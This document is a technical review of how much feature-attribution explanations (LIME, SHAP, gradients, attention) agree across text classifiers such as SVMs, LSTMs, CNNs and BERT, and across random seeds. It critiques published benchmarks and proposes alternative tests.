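But these figures compare the five models' built-in importance scores, and only the two SVMs' scores are the same quantity calculated in the same way. SVM weights and XGBoost scores are fixed after training, so a word has the same importance in every review, whereas a word's attention weight depends on the rest of the text.

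For BERT, the result also depends on which attention weights the researcher picks. Lai and colleagues found that the top words from BERT's last layer were closer to the SVM's than those from its first layer. *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance* describes an eight-layer BERT and attention from a marker at the end of the text, but another version of the same supplement describes 12 layers and a marker at the front, as the main paper does. It is therefore unclear exactly which attention weights produced the 0.21.

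On SST, the top one and top two words from the built-in scores of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random lists would. This suggests that the scores favour different kinds of words. An example review in the paper fits this explanation. XGBoost's top ten words include "is", "at", "to" and "and", none of which are in the LSTM's top ten.

### The highest-ranked words and the predicted label

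The overlap between models' top k words was mostly no higher for small k. It tended to rise with k on SST, rose or stayed level on Yelp, and showed no consistent trend on the hotel reviews. Lai and colleagues had predicted more overlap for small k, because models might agree about the most important words even if they disagree about minor ones.

This is weaker evidence against agreement on the top words than it may seem, because the overlap expected by chance also rises with k. In a sentence of 20 distinct words, it is 0.05 for k = 1 and about 0.15 for k = 5. A rise of 0.1 over that range might be due to chance alone, and a flat curve would mean that the models agree more on their top word, relative to chance, than on their top five. Still, agreement on the top word is low. With built-in scores, any two of the SVM, XGBoost and the LSTM had the same top word in under half of the texts (the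 average overlap for k = 1) on both Yelp and SST.

Lai and colleagues also expected models to share more words when they predict the same label. This was generally true of the SVM and the LSTM on SST. On Yelp, however, LIME gave the two models less overlap when they agreed on the label than when they disagreed, and all three methods gave this result on the hotel reviews. Lai and colleagues conclude that models can agree or disagree for different reasons.

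The overlap measure could also explain this result, because it uses absolute scores and so ignores whether a word counts for or against a label. For example, a restaurant review might praise fresh ingredients and complain about limited seating. Two models could overlap perfectly by both giving their highest scores to "fresh" and "limited", yet predict opposite labels because one puts more weight on the praise. Text length may matter too, since longer texts tend to have lower overlap and the texts on which two models disagree may differ in length from the rest.

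The groups are also very unequal in size. The SVM was wrong on 13.7% of the roughly 240 hotel reviews in the test set and the LSTM on 11.6%, so the two models disagreed on at most about 60 reviews, and possibly far fewer. The hotel result is therefore less certain than the others, but together the three tasks give little reason to think that models that predict the same label also highlight the same words.

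### Why LIME makes models look more alike

The SVM's and LSTM's important words overlapped more under LIME than under built-in importance on all three datasets and for every k. SHAP also tended to raise the overlap, but less strongly. Lai and colleagues report a similar pattern for the SVM and BERT, although the overlap remained low. On Yelp, that pair's overlap stayed below 0.3 under every method, so their ten-word lists shared fewer than five words on average.

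They compared BERT under LIME and SHAP only with the ℓ1 SVM and XGBoost, and give no average for BERT and the LSTM. The only LIME comparison of these two networks in the study is the example review mentioned above, which describes a burrito restaurant. Counting the shared words in the published top-ten lists gives:

| Pair | Shared words: built-in | Shared words: LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (ℓ2) and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
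| SVM (ℓ2) and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 | 5 |
| SVM (ℓ2) and BERT | 1 | 3 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 1 | 4 |
| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 4 |

The review has about 55 distinct words, so random lists would share just under two words on average. LIME increases the overlap for every pair except the LSTM and BERT, whose overlap falls from five words to four. One review cannot establish a trend, but this exception is a reason not to assume from the SVM results that LIME also brings the LSTM and BERT closer together.

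Part of LIME's effect comes from replacing several different quantities with one. An SVM weight and an attention weight could differ even if the two models used exactly the same words, and using LIME to explain both models reduces that source of disagreement. Some of it remains because Lai and colleagues' SVM produced only labels, so they had to give LIME fixed probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. LIME could therefore detect a word's effect on the SVM only when removing words changed the label, while for the LSTM it could also detect small changes in probability.

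The SHAP algorithm varies more between models. Lai and colleagues used one version for the SVMs, another for XGBoost and a third, based on gradients, for the LSTM and BERT. This may partly explain why SHAP increased the overlap less than LIME did. When they compared methods on one model, the overlap was generally well above chance, but they note BERT's SHAP scores as an exception. If the SHAP approximation works poorly on BERT, it would reduce BERT's overlap with other models regardless of which words BERT uses.

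LIME may also tend to select certain words whatever the model, which would raise the overlap. In the burrito review, "and" is in all four models' LIME lists but only one of their built-in lists. It occurs three times, and LIME removes all three at once, which may give it a larger effect. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because "the" occurs four times and is in only one of the LIME lists.

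The linear form of the explanation hides differences in how models combine words. Suppose three models look only at "cold" and "slow" when deciding whether a restaurant review is negative. One outputs 1 only if both words are present, another outputs 1 if either is present, and the last adds half a point for each. For a review that contains both words, a simplified LIME that keeps each word in half of its samples and gives every sample equal weight would produce these scores:

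| Rule | Linear fit: each word | Shapley value: each word | Occlusion: each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Either word is enough | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Half a point for each | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The linear fit and the Shapley value are the same for all three models, though the models would respond differently if "slow" were removed from the review. The identical word lists correctly show that all three models depend on the same two words, but they are not evidence that the models use those words in the same way.

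However, fitting a linear model to each classifier cannot by itself make the two share words. If one classifier depended only on "cold" and the other only on "slow", a good linear fit would give each a different top word. The higher overlap under LIME is therefore some evidence that the SVM and the LSTM respond to the same words, and LIME's sampling noise probably lowers that overlap. The strength of this evidence depends on how much LIME favours certain words regardless of the model. One way to check would be to train two models on the same texts with unrelated labels, such as sentiment and author. The overlap LIME found between those models would be a better chance level than the overlap between randomly picked words.

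### Agreement within and between model classes

A much larger comparison used tabular data, in which each example is a row of numbers. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets with three seeds each, for a total of 360 models. Four kinds were tree-based, including XGBoost, and the fifth was logistic regression, which is linear. The paper compared the models' SHAP scores only on examples for which all five predicted the same label, 68.3% on average. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1.

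Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for pairs of one tree-based and one linear model. Although every pair agreed on the label, 35.4% of all pairs had a correlation under 0.5. This supports Lai and colleagues' finding that models can make the same prediction from different evidence.

None of the 24 datasets consists of running text. Two are labeled NLP (natural language processing), a spam dataset with 57 features and a document dataset with 856, but the models receive them as fixed columns of features. On the document dataset, 61.4% of pairs had a correlation under 0.5, compared with 12.3% on a banknote dataset with four features. The study includes no CNN, LSTM or BERT, and Thackshanaramana leaves open whether the result extends to transformers.

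The study does include a simple neural network, a multilayer perceptron, in a separate comparison:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 |

Linear and tree-based models agree strongly within a class and much less between classes, but two neural networks agree only slightly more with each other (0.552) than with a different kind of model (0.509). Thackshanaramana attributes this to random variation in training and describes it as a limitation of the account. This result is the most relevant to text classifiers because the CNN, the LSTM and BERT are all neural networks. If two networks of the same type can differ this much, a low correlation between two types is weak evidence that model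 type causes the difference.

Thackshanaramana considers another experiment the strongest evidence that model class causes the disagreement. With identical training data, XGBoost models trained from different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with each other across 20 datasets, but only 0.369 with a logistic regression. The perfect correlation probably means that the seed changed nothing. XGBoost does not sample rows or columns at random by default, so the experiment may have compared identical models. The correlation of 0.717 between different tree-based models is a more realistic figure for agreement within a class.

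The study also gives a mathematical reason for the gap. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, so other features don't affect it. In a tree-based model, the score can depend on the values of other features. If the true pattern in the data involves such interactions, the two kinds of scores will still differ no matter how much data is available. This argument applies less directly to an LSTM and BERT, because both can represent interactions between words.

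In Thackshanaramana's LIME results on five of the datasets, the correlation was 0.658 for two tree-based models and 0.580 for a tree-based and a linear model. That gap of 0.078 compares with 0.261 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana argues that LIME narrows the gap because it approximates every model with a linear one. The figures fit that explanation, since agreement between tree-based and linear models was much higher than with SHAP, while agreement between tree-based models was about the same. But the SHAP figures cover all 24 datasets, and the five used for LIME have at most 20 features each. Because tree-based and linear models agreed less on datasets with many features, some of the difference may come from the choice of datasets.

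### Agreement between image networks

Results for images do not follow the same pattern. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pretrained convolutional networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They kept the networks fixed and trained a small network on top of each one ten times, with different seeds and data splits. They then compared heat maps for the same images using three methods. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer, pixel masking is a form of occlusion that hides square patches of three sizes, and LIME hides irregular regions.

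For pixel masking, the average correlations between architectures were near zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19, two versions of the same design. The correlations were low for LIME and moderate for Grad-CAM. LIME and pixel masking use only a model's outputs, while Grad-CAM also uses its internal layers. Lai and colleagues suggest that LIME makes text models look alike because it depends only on their outputs. If that were true of such methods in general, Grad-CAM should have had the lowest agreement of the three, but it had the highest.

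Some of the differences between methods may have technical causes. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged ten heat maps per architecture for Grad-CAM and LIME, which removes noise, but they used only one version of each model for pixel masking because it was so slow. Grad-CAM's maps are also smoother because the method enlarges them from a coarse grid. LIME's linear approximation explained only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the models' outputs. The near-zero agreement for pixel masking therefore does not prove that the networks relied on unrelated parts of the images.

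Another of their results suggests a real difference between the models. People's ratings of authenticity were closely related to their ratings of image quality. When the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could explain was removed, the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no correlation with what remained, while those of the other four models still had a weak one. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other models. In this case, the models probably agree so little at least partly because they use different evidence.

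Within one architecture, the ten versions agreed well, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. But since the pretrained networks never changed, these figures measure only how stable the small added network is. Fine-tuning a BERT classifier changes all of its parameters, so its explanations could vary more.

### The missing comparison of a CNN, an LSTM and BERT

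No published study appears to have measured cross-model agreement among a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on the same texts, though several have come close. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) trains all three on four datasets and uses Kendall's tau and top-5 overlap, but it uses them to study how explanations change when the input changes slightly. Atanasova and colleagues also trained all three, but scored each model's explanations separately. The thesis *Impacts of Model Choice in XAI* applies SHAP to several types of models on sentiment data and compares each model's explanations with words that people marked as evidence.

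Separate plausibility scores cannot replace a direct comparison of the words each model highlights. Suppose people marked ten words in a review, and the top five words from a CNN and the top five from BERT are all among those ten. Both models get the same plausibility score, but their lists could be identical or have no words in common.

A direct comparison would need little more than the attributions that such studies already compute, but it would need more than one measure of agreement. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of different models with similar accuracy and found that both the choice of metric and the tuning of the models' training settings affected the results. The most important addition would be several trained copies of each architecture. Lai and colleagues do not report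 the overlap between two LSTMs or two BERT models trained from different seeds, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement behind their 0.21 comes from the architecture.

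## How much changes when only the random seed changes

Two LSTMs trained on the same reviews usually do not have identical top words. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of new parameters, the order of the examples and, in many networks, which units to switch off at each step (dropout). A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing it produces a different model of the same architecture. A difference between architectures is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between seeds.

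Correlations between seeds give a baseline for correlations between architectures. Suppose that attributions correlate at 0.4 on average between LSTMs trained with different seeds, and at 0.9 between BERT models trained with different seeds. If both architectures used the same evidence and each seed only added its own random noise, an LSTM and a BERT model should correlate at about √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. A measured correlation of 0.58 would then be no evidence that the architectures differ, while 0.2 would be strong evidence. Top-k overlap has no equally simple formula, but a researcher can still check whether overlap is lower between architectures than within each one.

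Many experiments don't vary the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language processing, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

### Four transformers, each trained twice

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured the effect of the seed on BERT and three related models. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, and DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller networks trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa. The four datasets were financial headlines, the SST sentences, full film reviews (IMDB), and short biographies that the model had to classify by profession.

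Each classifier averaged the transformer's output vectors and passed the result through two new layers. Zafar and colleagues trained every classifier twice, with different random starting values for the new layers. The two versions gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the test texts, depending on the dataset and transformer. For those texts, Zafar and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the top quarter of the tokens in the two versions' explanations.

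They used four methods: the length of the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses only the model's outputs. Averaging their results over the four datasets gives these overlaps between the two versions of each classifier:

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
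| Gradient | 69% | 56% | 77% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 63% | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| Integrated gradients | 53% | 40% | 74% | 59% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 60% | 70% | 63% |

Random picks of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14%, so all these figures are far above chance. An overlap of 69% means the lists share about 82% of their tokens, and 40% means they share 57%. The overlap varies widely between texts. For one sentence praising a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", both BERT models predicted "positive", but their lists of six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common, while for another sentence the lists were identical.

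Agreement between seeds also depends on the transformer. DistilBERT has the highest overlap under all four methods and RoBERTa the lowest, so a researcher cannot assume that seed variation measured on one transformer holds for the others. However, with only two models per transformer and dataset, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The figures probably understate the variation in ordinary fine-tuning. Zafar and colleagues trained at most the last two layers of each transformer, and sometimes none, so the two versions shared most of their parameters.

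### A trained model against one with a random top

Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" one. If an attribution reflects what a model has learned, it should change more when the learning is removed than when someone merely repeats the training. The averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and transformer were:

| Method | Two trained versions | Trained and untrained |
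|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the trained models from the untrained ones. For the gradient, a trained model's top tokens were as similar to an untrained model's as to a second trained model's.

For the "untrained" model, Zafar and colleagues took the first trained classifier and randomised only the layers on top, leaving its transformer unchanged. The gradient for a word is the product of two parts: how the word affects the averaged output vector, and how that vector affects the label. Randomising the top layers directly changes only the second part, which is the same for every word in the text. A word with a strong effect on the averaged vector will therefore tend to have a long gradient whatever the weights in the top layers. The result is good evidence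 that gradient length reflects little of what the top layers have learned, but it does not show that training has no effect on gradients.

In a masking test, Zafar and colleagues hid tokens in order of importance until the predicted label changed. For the untrained BERT classifier on SST, this took 26% of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order and 49% in a random order. They count this as a failure because the method scored better than chance on a model that had learned nothing about the task. But even an untrained network computes its output from its input, and a faithful method should find the words that affect that output. The experiment better supports reporting an untrained model's score alongside the trained model's than rejecting KernelSHAP.

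### CNNs and LSTMs

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained ten CNNs and ten bidirectional LSTMs, all with attention layers, on each of several text datasets. They looked at the top 20% of words by attention, and also used gradients and LIME. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point on SST for both architectures.

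If the 40% to 60% variation is a Jaccard distance, the measure that Madhyastha and Jain define, two seeds of one architecture overlap by 0.4 to 0.6. The LSTM and BERT, for which Lai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.21, would then differ more than two seeds do. This comparison is only rough, because the datasets and list lengths differ and attention is not the same quantity in the two networks.

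Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained eight LSTMs with different seeds to see how much attention weights normally vary. They wanted a baseline for Jain and Wallace's finding that one can often replace an LSTM's attention weights with very different ones without changing its prediction. On SST the weights were stable across seeds, so the replacements were unusual. For patients without diabetes in a dataset of hospital records, changing the seed already gave very different weights, so the replacements were less remarkable. *SEAT* (2022) also measured attention across seeds on SST but judged it unstable, so there is no settled baseline even for one dataset and one type of score.

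Changing the seed also changes more in some architectures than in others. A CNN or LSTM usually starts with random values everywhere except in its word vectors, whereas a fine-tuned BERT starts from the same pretrained network every time, with only the new layers random. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each source of randomness to separate their effects. On tabular data, changing the starting values generally reduced the overlap between attributions more than changing the order of examples or the dropout did, while on images the differences were smaller. If text networks behave like the tabular ones, BERT's attributions could be more stable than an LSTM's simply because less of BERT starts out random.

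### Two hundred seeds on news articles and first names

Full fine-tuning can produce much larger differences than those in Zafar and colleagues' experiment. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, with 200 seeds to separate news from opinion articles. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The study explained the models' predictions for two short news texts with LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the layers. The correlation between explanations from different seeds was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Among the 100 models with the closest accuracies, the correlations were no higher, at 0.13 and 0.38, so a few bad models did not cause the disagreement.

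In an example from the study, the high-scoring words for two seeds were mainly punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. For a third seed, political actors such as "government" and "European Union" scored high. All three models correctly classified the text as news.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) then tested how the task affects this variation. They built 10,000 ten-word sentences in which the only difference between the classes was a first name, "John" or "James", and fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models. For each sentence, they correlated the LRP scores from each of 100 equally accurate models with the average scores from the other 99. The correlation was close to 1, and the models' LRP scores assigned nearly all the relevance to the name.

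They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that a model could recognise the second class only by the absence of "John". The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7 because no word in its sentences identified the class. Among real texts, stability differed between the astrophysics and mathematics abstracts and the French press articles. Loncour and colleagues attribute this to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts, though the texts also differed in language and length.

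The 0.7 is not directly comparable with Bogaert and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.39, because it is a correlation with an average over 99 models, and averaging removes most of the noise from that side. If each model's scores are a shared pattern plus independent noise, the correlation with the average is roughly the square root of the correlation between two models. A value of 0.7 then corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models. On Loncour and colleagues' scale, 0.15 would become about 0.39, and 0.39 would become about 0.62.

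### Speech classifiers and the size of the scored unit

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) uses agreement between seeds to score explanation methods. It covers recorded speech, not text, but it shows how much the score depends on what counts as one unit of input.

One study fine-tuned wav2vec2, a pretrained speech transformer, with nine seeds per task. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, to identify the speaker, and to recognise the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. The explanation methods were gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation, a form of occlusion. For each of the 36 pairs of seeds, the study measured how much the two models' top 20% of units, ranked by importance, overlapped. The overlap expected by chance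 is about 0.2, and an overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33.

Most scores were below 0.6 when the units were very small. LIME and feature ablation hid 10 milliseconds of sound at a time, which is much shorter than a word, and LIME was often barely above chance. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable, but even its agreement did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks. The best result was a median of about 0.7 for gender, when integrated gradients scored the output of the network's first block instead of the raw sound.

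Combining the scores for small pieces of audio into one score per word afterwards did not improve agreement on the spoken commands, which stayed below 0.6. Hiding whole words from the start made LIME and feature ablation much more consistent across seeds on the commands, though less so for location than for action and object. The likely reason is that removing 10 milliseconds from a word leaves enough sound for the model to recognise it, so the measured effects are tiny and noisy, and adding them up does not recover the effect of removing the whole word. BERT's word pieces could cause a milder version of the same problem.

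The methods were still unreliable for identifying gender or speaker when applied to whole words, because the clues to a voice are spread over the entire recording. As with the missing first name, agreement was high only when a few specific units determined the label.

### Noisy methods or different evidence

Shen and colleagues treat low agreement between seeds as a fault in the explanation method. They assume that models with the same pretrained starting point and nearly perfect accuracy rely on similar features, so a reliable method should highlight the same ones. Atanasova and colleagues also compare seeds when they measure rationale consistency, but they account for how similar the models are internally. Without such a check, Shen and colleagues' argument depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that equal predictions imply equal reasoning.

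Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, conclude the opposite from experiments on images, that the explanation methods were working and their networks had learned different features. They trained a simple classifier that could usually identify which of two networks an attribution came from, even when the networks differed only in their seed. Attributions for support vector machines, however, were nearly indistinguishable after retraining. Standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly related to consistency.

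The support vector machines show that the methods give stable results when the model stays nearly the same, but they don't show that the networks used different evidence, because a method could also exaggerate small differences between networks. The test is also very sensitive, since a classifier can learn to recognise a small but consistent difference between two sets of heat maps that highlight almost the same regions.

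Madhyastha and Jain provide better evidence that the models contribute to the disagreement. They kept the explanation methods the same but changed training to repeatedly average the parameters from successive steps. In one comparison, this reduced the divergence between seeds' attention weights by about 60%, and gradients and LIME also became more consistent. Accuracy stayed about the same on most datasets.

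Rerunning the method on a single model can help separate the two explanations, because it isolates sampling noise. *SAM* (2020) reports that this noise often changes LIME's heat maps for images. Gradients and integrated gradients don't use such sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain their disagreement in Zafar and colleagues' experiment.

Another option is to use a task with a known answer, like the sentences with "John" and "James". The near-perfect agreement there shows that noise does not always dominate LRP on RoBERTa. However, one very high score can keep the correlation high even when the other scores are very noisy. If "John" scores 1 and the other nine words have random scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, two attributions will correlate at about 0.98 even though they rank those nine words in unrelated orders.

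For ordinary texts, a more direct test is to exchange the word lists. Take two models, A and B, that predict the same label, and hide each model's top words first from A and then from B. The drops in the predicted probability might be:

| Model tested | Hiding A's top words | Hiding B's top words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each model depends more on its own list, which is evidence that the two models learned to use different words and that the method detected this difference. If all four drops were about 0.4, the lists would be interchangeable, and we could learn little from their differences about how the models differ. If the drops were no larger than those from hiding random words, that would suggest that the method had failed, or that the text contains so much redundant evidence that hiding a few words has little effect.

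Zafar and colleagues ran a masking test on each model but did not swap the word lists between models. The swap would work equally well for an LSTM and BERT, because it compares the drops that two lists cause in the same model. Running it also on several pairs of LSTMs that differ only in seed would show whether an LSTM and BERT differ more in the words they depend on than two LSTMs do.

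## One benchmark of CNN, LSTM and BERT on three datasets

Atanasova and colleagues trained CNN, LSTM and BERT classifiers on the same three datasets, with five seeds per architecture, and ran the same explanation methods on all of them. They scored the explanations for faithfulness and plausibility but did not directly compare the words highlighted for each architecture. The scores are also harder to compare between architectures than they look.

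### Tasks, models and methods

The first dataset, e-SNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets consist of film reviews and tweets, and the task is to identify their sentiment. In all three datasets, people have marked the words that justify each label.

| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Average length | Words marked |
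|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 9,824 | 27.4 | 5.3 |
| Film reviews | 1,399 | 199 | 834.9 | 56.2 |
| Tweets | 21,983 | 2,748 | 20.5 | 10.0 |

The CNN and LSTM start from GloVe, a published set of pretrained word vectors. BERT is the smaller of its two versions. The benchmark measures performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes. The averages on the test texts, with standard deviations over the five seeds, were:

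| Model | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.768 ± 0.002 | 0.773 ± 0.005 | 0.730 ± 0.007 |
| LSTM | 0.793 ± 0.009 | 0.567 ± 0.019 | 0.727 ± 0.004 |
| BERT | 0.892 ± 0.002 | 0.856 ± 0.018 | 0.781 ± 0.009 |

With two equally common classes, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5, so the LSTM learned little from the film reviews. Atanasova and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' length. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0.333, the average of 0.667 for one class and zero for the other.

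The explanation methods are occlusion with a zero vector, Shapley sampling, LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. The last three give a vector for each word, which Atanasova and colleagues reduce to one number using either the mean or the L2 norm, making nine procedures in all. With the mean, gradient times input ranks words exactly as the standard formula does, because the mean is the usual sum divided by the number of dimensions. The L2 norm makes it effectively a different method, because its scores can no longer be negative.

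### Five measures, none of them between architectures

The benchmark scores each procedure on five properties. It measures plausibility as agreement with the human markings, using average precision. Suppose people marked two words in a text and an attribution ranks them first and third. Precision is 1 at the first rank, where the only word so far is marked, and 2/3 at the third, where two of three are. The average precision is the mean of these two values, or about 0.83.

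The faithfulness score comes from a test that masks words in steps of 10% and measures F1 at each step. The paper's formula describes the area under the drop in F1, but the published scores only make sense as the area under F1 itself. On the film reviews, the LSTM's F1 could fall by only about 23 points before matching that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, yet its scores run from 36 to 46. A score is therefore roughly the average F1 during masking, times 100, and lower scores mean more faithful explanations.

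Another measure, confidence indication, tests how well the word scores predict the model's confidence in its answer. Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion generally do best, as Atanasova and colleagues expected, because these methods work from changes in the model's output.

Dataset consistency measures whether pairs of texts that produce similar activations inside one model also get similar attributions. The correlations are low to moderate, and for the same method they can differ between architectures. For the L2 gradient on film reviews, the correlation was 0.43 on the CNN, −0.04 on BERT and −0.17 on the LSTM.

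Rationale consistency is the measure closest to cross-model agreement. For a given text, it compares two models of the same architecture by how much their activations differ and how much their attributions differ. With a good explanation method, these two differences should be highly correlated. Atanasova and colleagues include untrained models with random weights to get some very dissimilar pairs, so a method might do well just by distinguishing trained from untrained models, even if it misses subtler differences between trained ones. The CNN result on film reviews also needs caution, because random word scores had a correlation of 0.43 there, when one would expect zero. The best real method reached 0.59.

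Atanasova and colleagues left out pairs of different architectures because they expected such models to reason differently. That is a sensible reason not to judge a method on such pairs, but it means they assumed a difference between architectures without measuring it. Activations would also be hard to compare between a CNN and BERT, which have no matching layers.

Comparing the attributions themselves would not require matching layers. The benchmark's fifteen trained models per dataset form 105 pairs, 75 between different architectures and 30 within the same architecture, and those 30 could serve as the seed baseline.

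### Where the faithfulness rankings match

The table gives the masking scores for seven of the nine procedures on the two datasets with short texts. Lower is better.

| Method | e-SNLI: CNN | e-SNLI: LSTM | e-SNLI: BERT | Tweets: CNN | Tweets: LSTM | Tweets: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2) | 34.2 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input (L2) | 31.6 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
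| Guided backpropagation (L2) | 34.2 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input (mean) | 47.1 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 48.7 | 55.5 |
| Occlusion | 54.3 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 51.8 | 51.1 | 56.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 42.2 |

The gradient methods with the L2 norm score highest on all three architectures, including on the film reviews. They usually beat the perturbation methods (occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME) by 10 points or more, but mostly differ from one another by less than the variation between seeds.

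Below the top methods, the rankings differ between classifiers. On the tweets, LIME is the best perturbation method for BERT, at 42.2 ± 7.9, but the worst of all nine procedures for the CNN, at 65.8 ± 1.6. The CNN's F1 on complete tweets is 73.0 on the same scale, so hiding words in LIME's order did little to reduce its performance. Testing LIME on the CNN alone would not have shown how well it works for BERT.

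The settings may be part of the reason. The paper also lists how many computing operations each method took. On the tweets, LIME took about as many as occlusion on the CNN (15,200 against 14,000) but 48 times as many on BERT (28.2 million against 586,000). Occlusion runs the model about once per word, so if these counts are right, LIME used around 20 samples per tweet on the CNN and around 1,000 on BERT. Twenty samples are too few for a reliable linear fit to a 20-word tweet. Operation counts can miss part of the work, so this is only a possibility, but it would mean that the gap comes more from sampling than from architecture.

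It is also hard to tell which faithfulness scores are better than chance, because the benchmark gives only one random-order score per dataset (56.1 for e-SNLI, 49.3 for film reviews and 56.5 for tweets) and the paper does not specify which model these scores come from. Both consistency measures have a separate baseline for each architecture. Faithfulness needs them too, since a random order should give different results on models whose F1 starts at different levels and falls at different rates.

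On the film reviews, all nine procedures beat the random-order score of 49.3 on the LSTM, but occlusion scores 69.0 on BERT. If 49.3 were BERT's own baseline, hiding the words that occlusion ranks highest would hurt BERT's performance far less than hiding random words, which is hard to believe. One entry may also be a copying error, since Shapley sampling on BERT has exactly the same mean and standard deviation on e-SNLI as the random order (56.05 ± 0.71).

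### Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The plain gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so it leaves out units that lower the chosen class's score.

BERT uses a different function, GELU, in its feed-forward blocks, and an LSTM's gates and memory use sigmoid and tanh functions. With no ReLU to modify, guided backpropagation is just the plain gradient under another name. The CNN in the benchmark does apply a ReLU after its convolution, so there the two methods could differ. Yet their masking scores after L2 reduction are nearly identical on all three architectures:

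| Model and method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: gradient | 34.16 | 49.04 | 35.67 |
| CNN: guided backpropagation | 34.16 | 49.80 | 35.60 |
| LSTM: gradient | 38.26 | 36.22 | 37.23 |
| LSTM: guided backpropagation | 38.17 | 35.87 | 37.21 |
| BERT: gradient | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| BERT: guided backpropagation | 38.01 | 49.47 | 39.26 |

Software could explain the match on the CNN. Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods, applies guided backpropagation only at ReLUs defined as separate components of the network. If the code calls ReLU as a function instead, Captum returns ordinary gradients labelled as guided backpropagation, a problem its documentation warns about. The paper does not name its software, so this is only a possible explanation. Another is that removing the negative gradients happened to have little effect on the ranking of the words.

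The results for the mean suggest a second hidden difference. On the tweets, BERT scores 39.2 for the mean of the gradient and 57.6 for the mean of guided backpropagation, even though both should start from the same vectors. The simplest explanation is that the software took the absolute value of each entry in the plain gradient before averaging, but kept the signs for guided backpropagation. The gradient mean would then rank words by the L1 norm, while positive and negative entries would cancel in the guided backpropagation mean.

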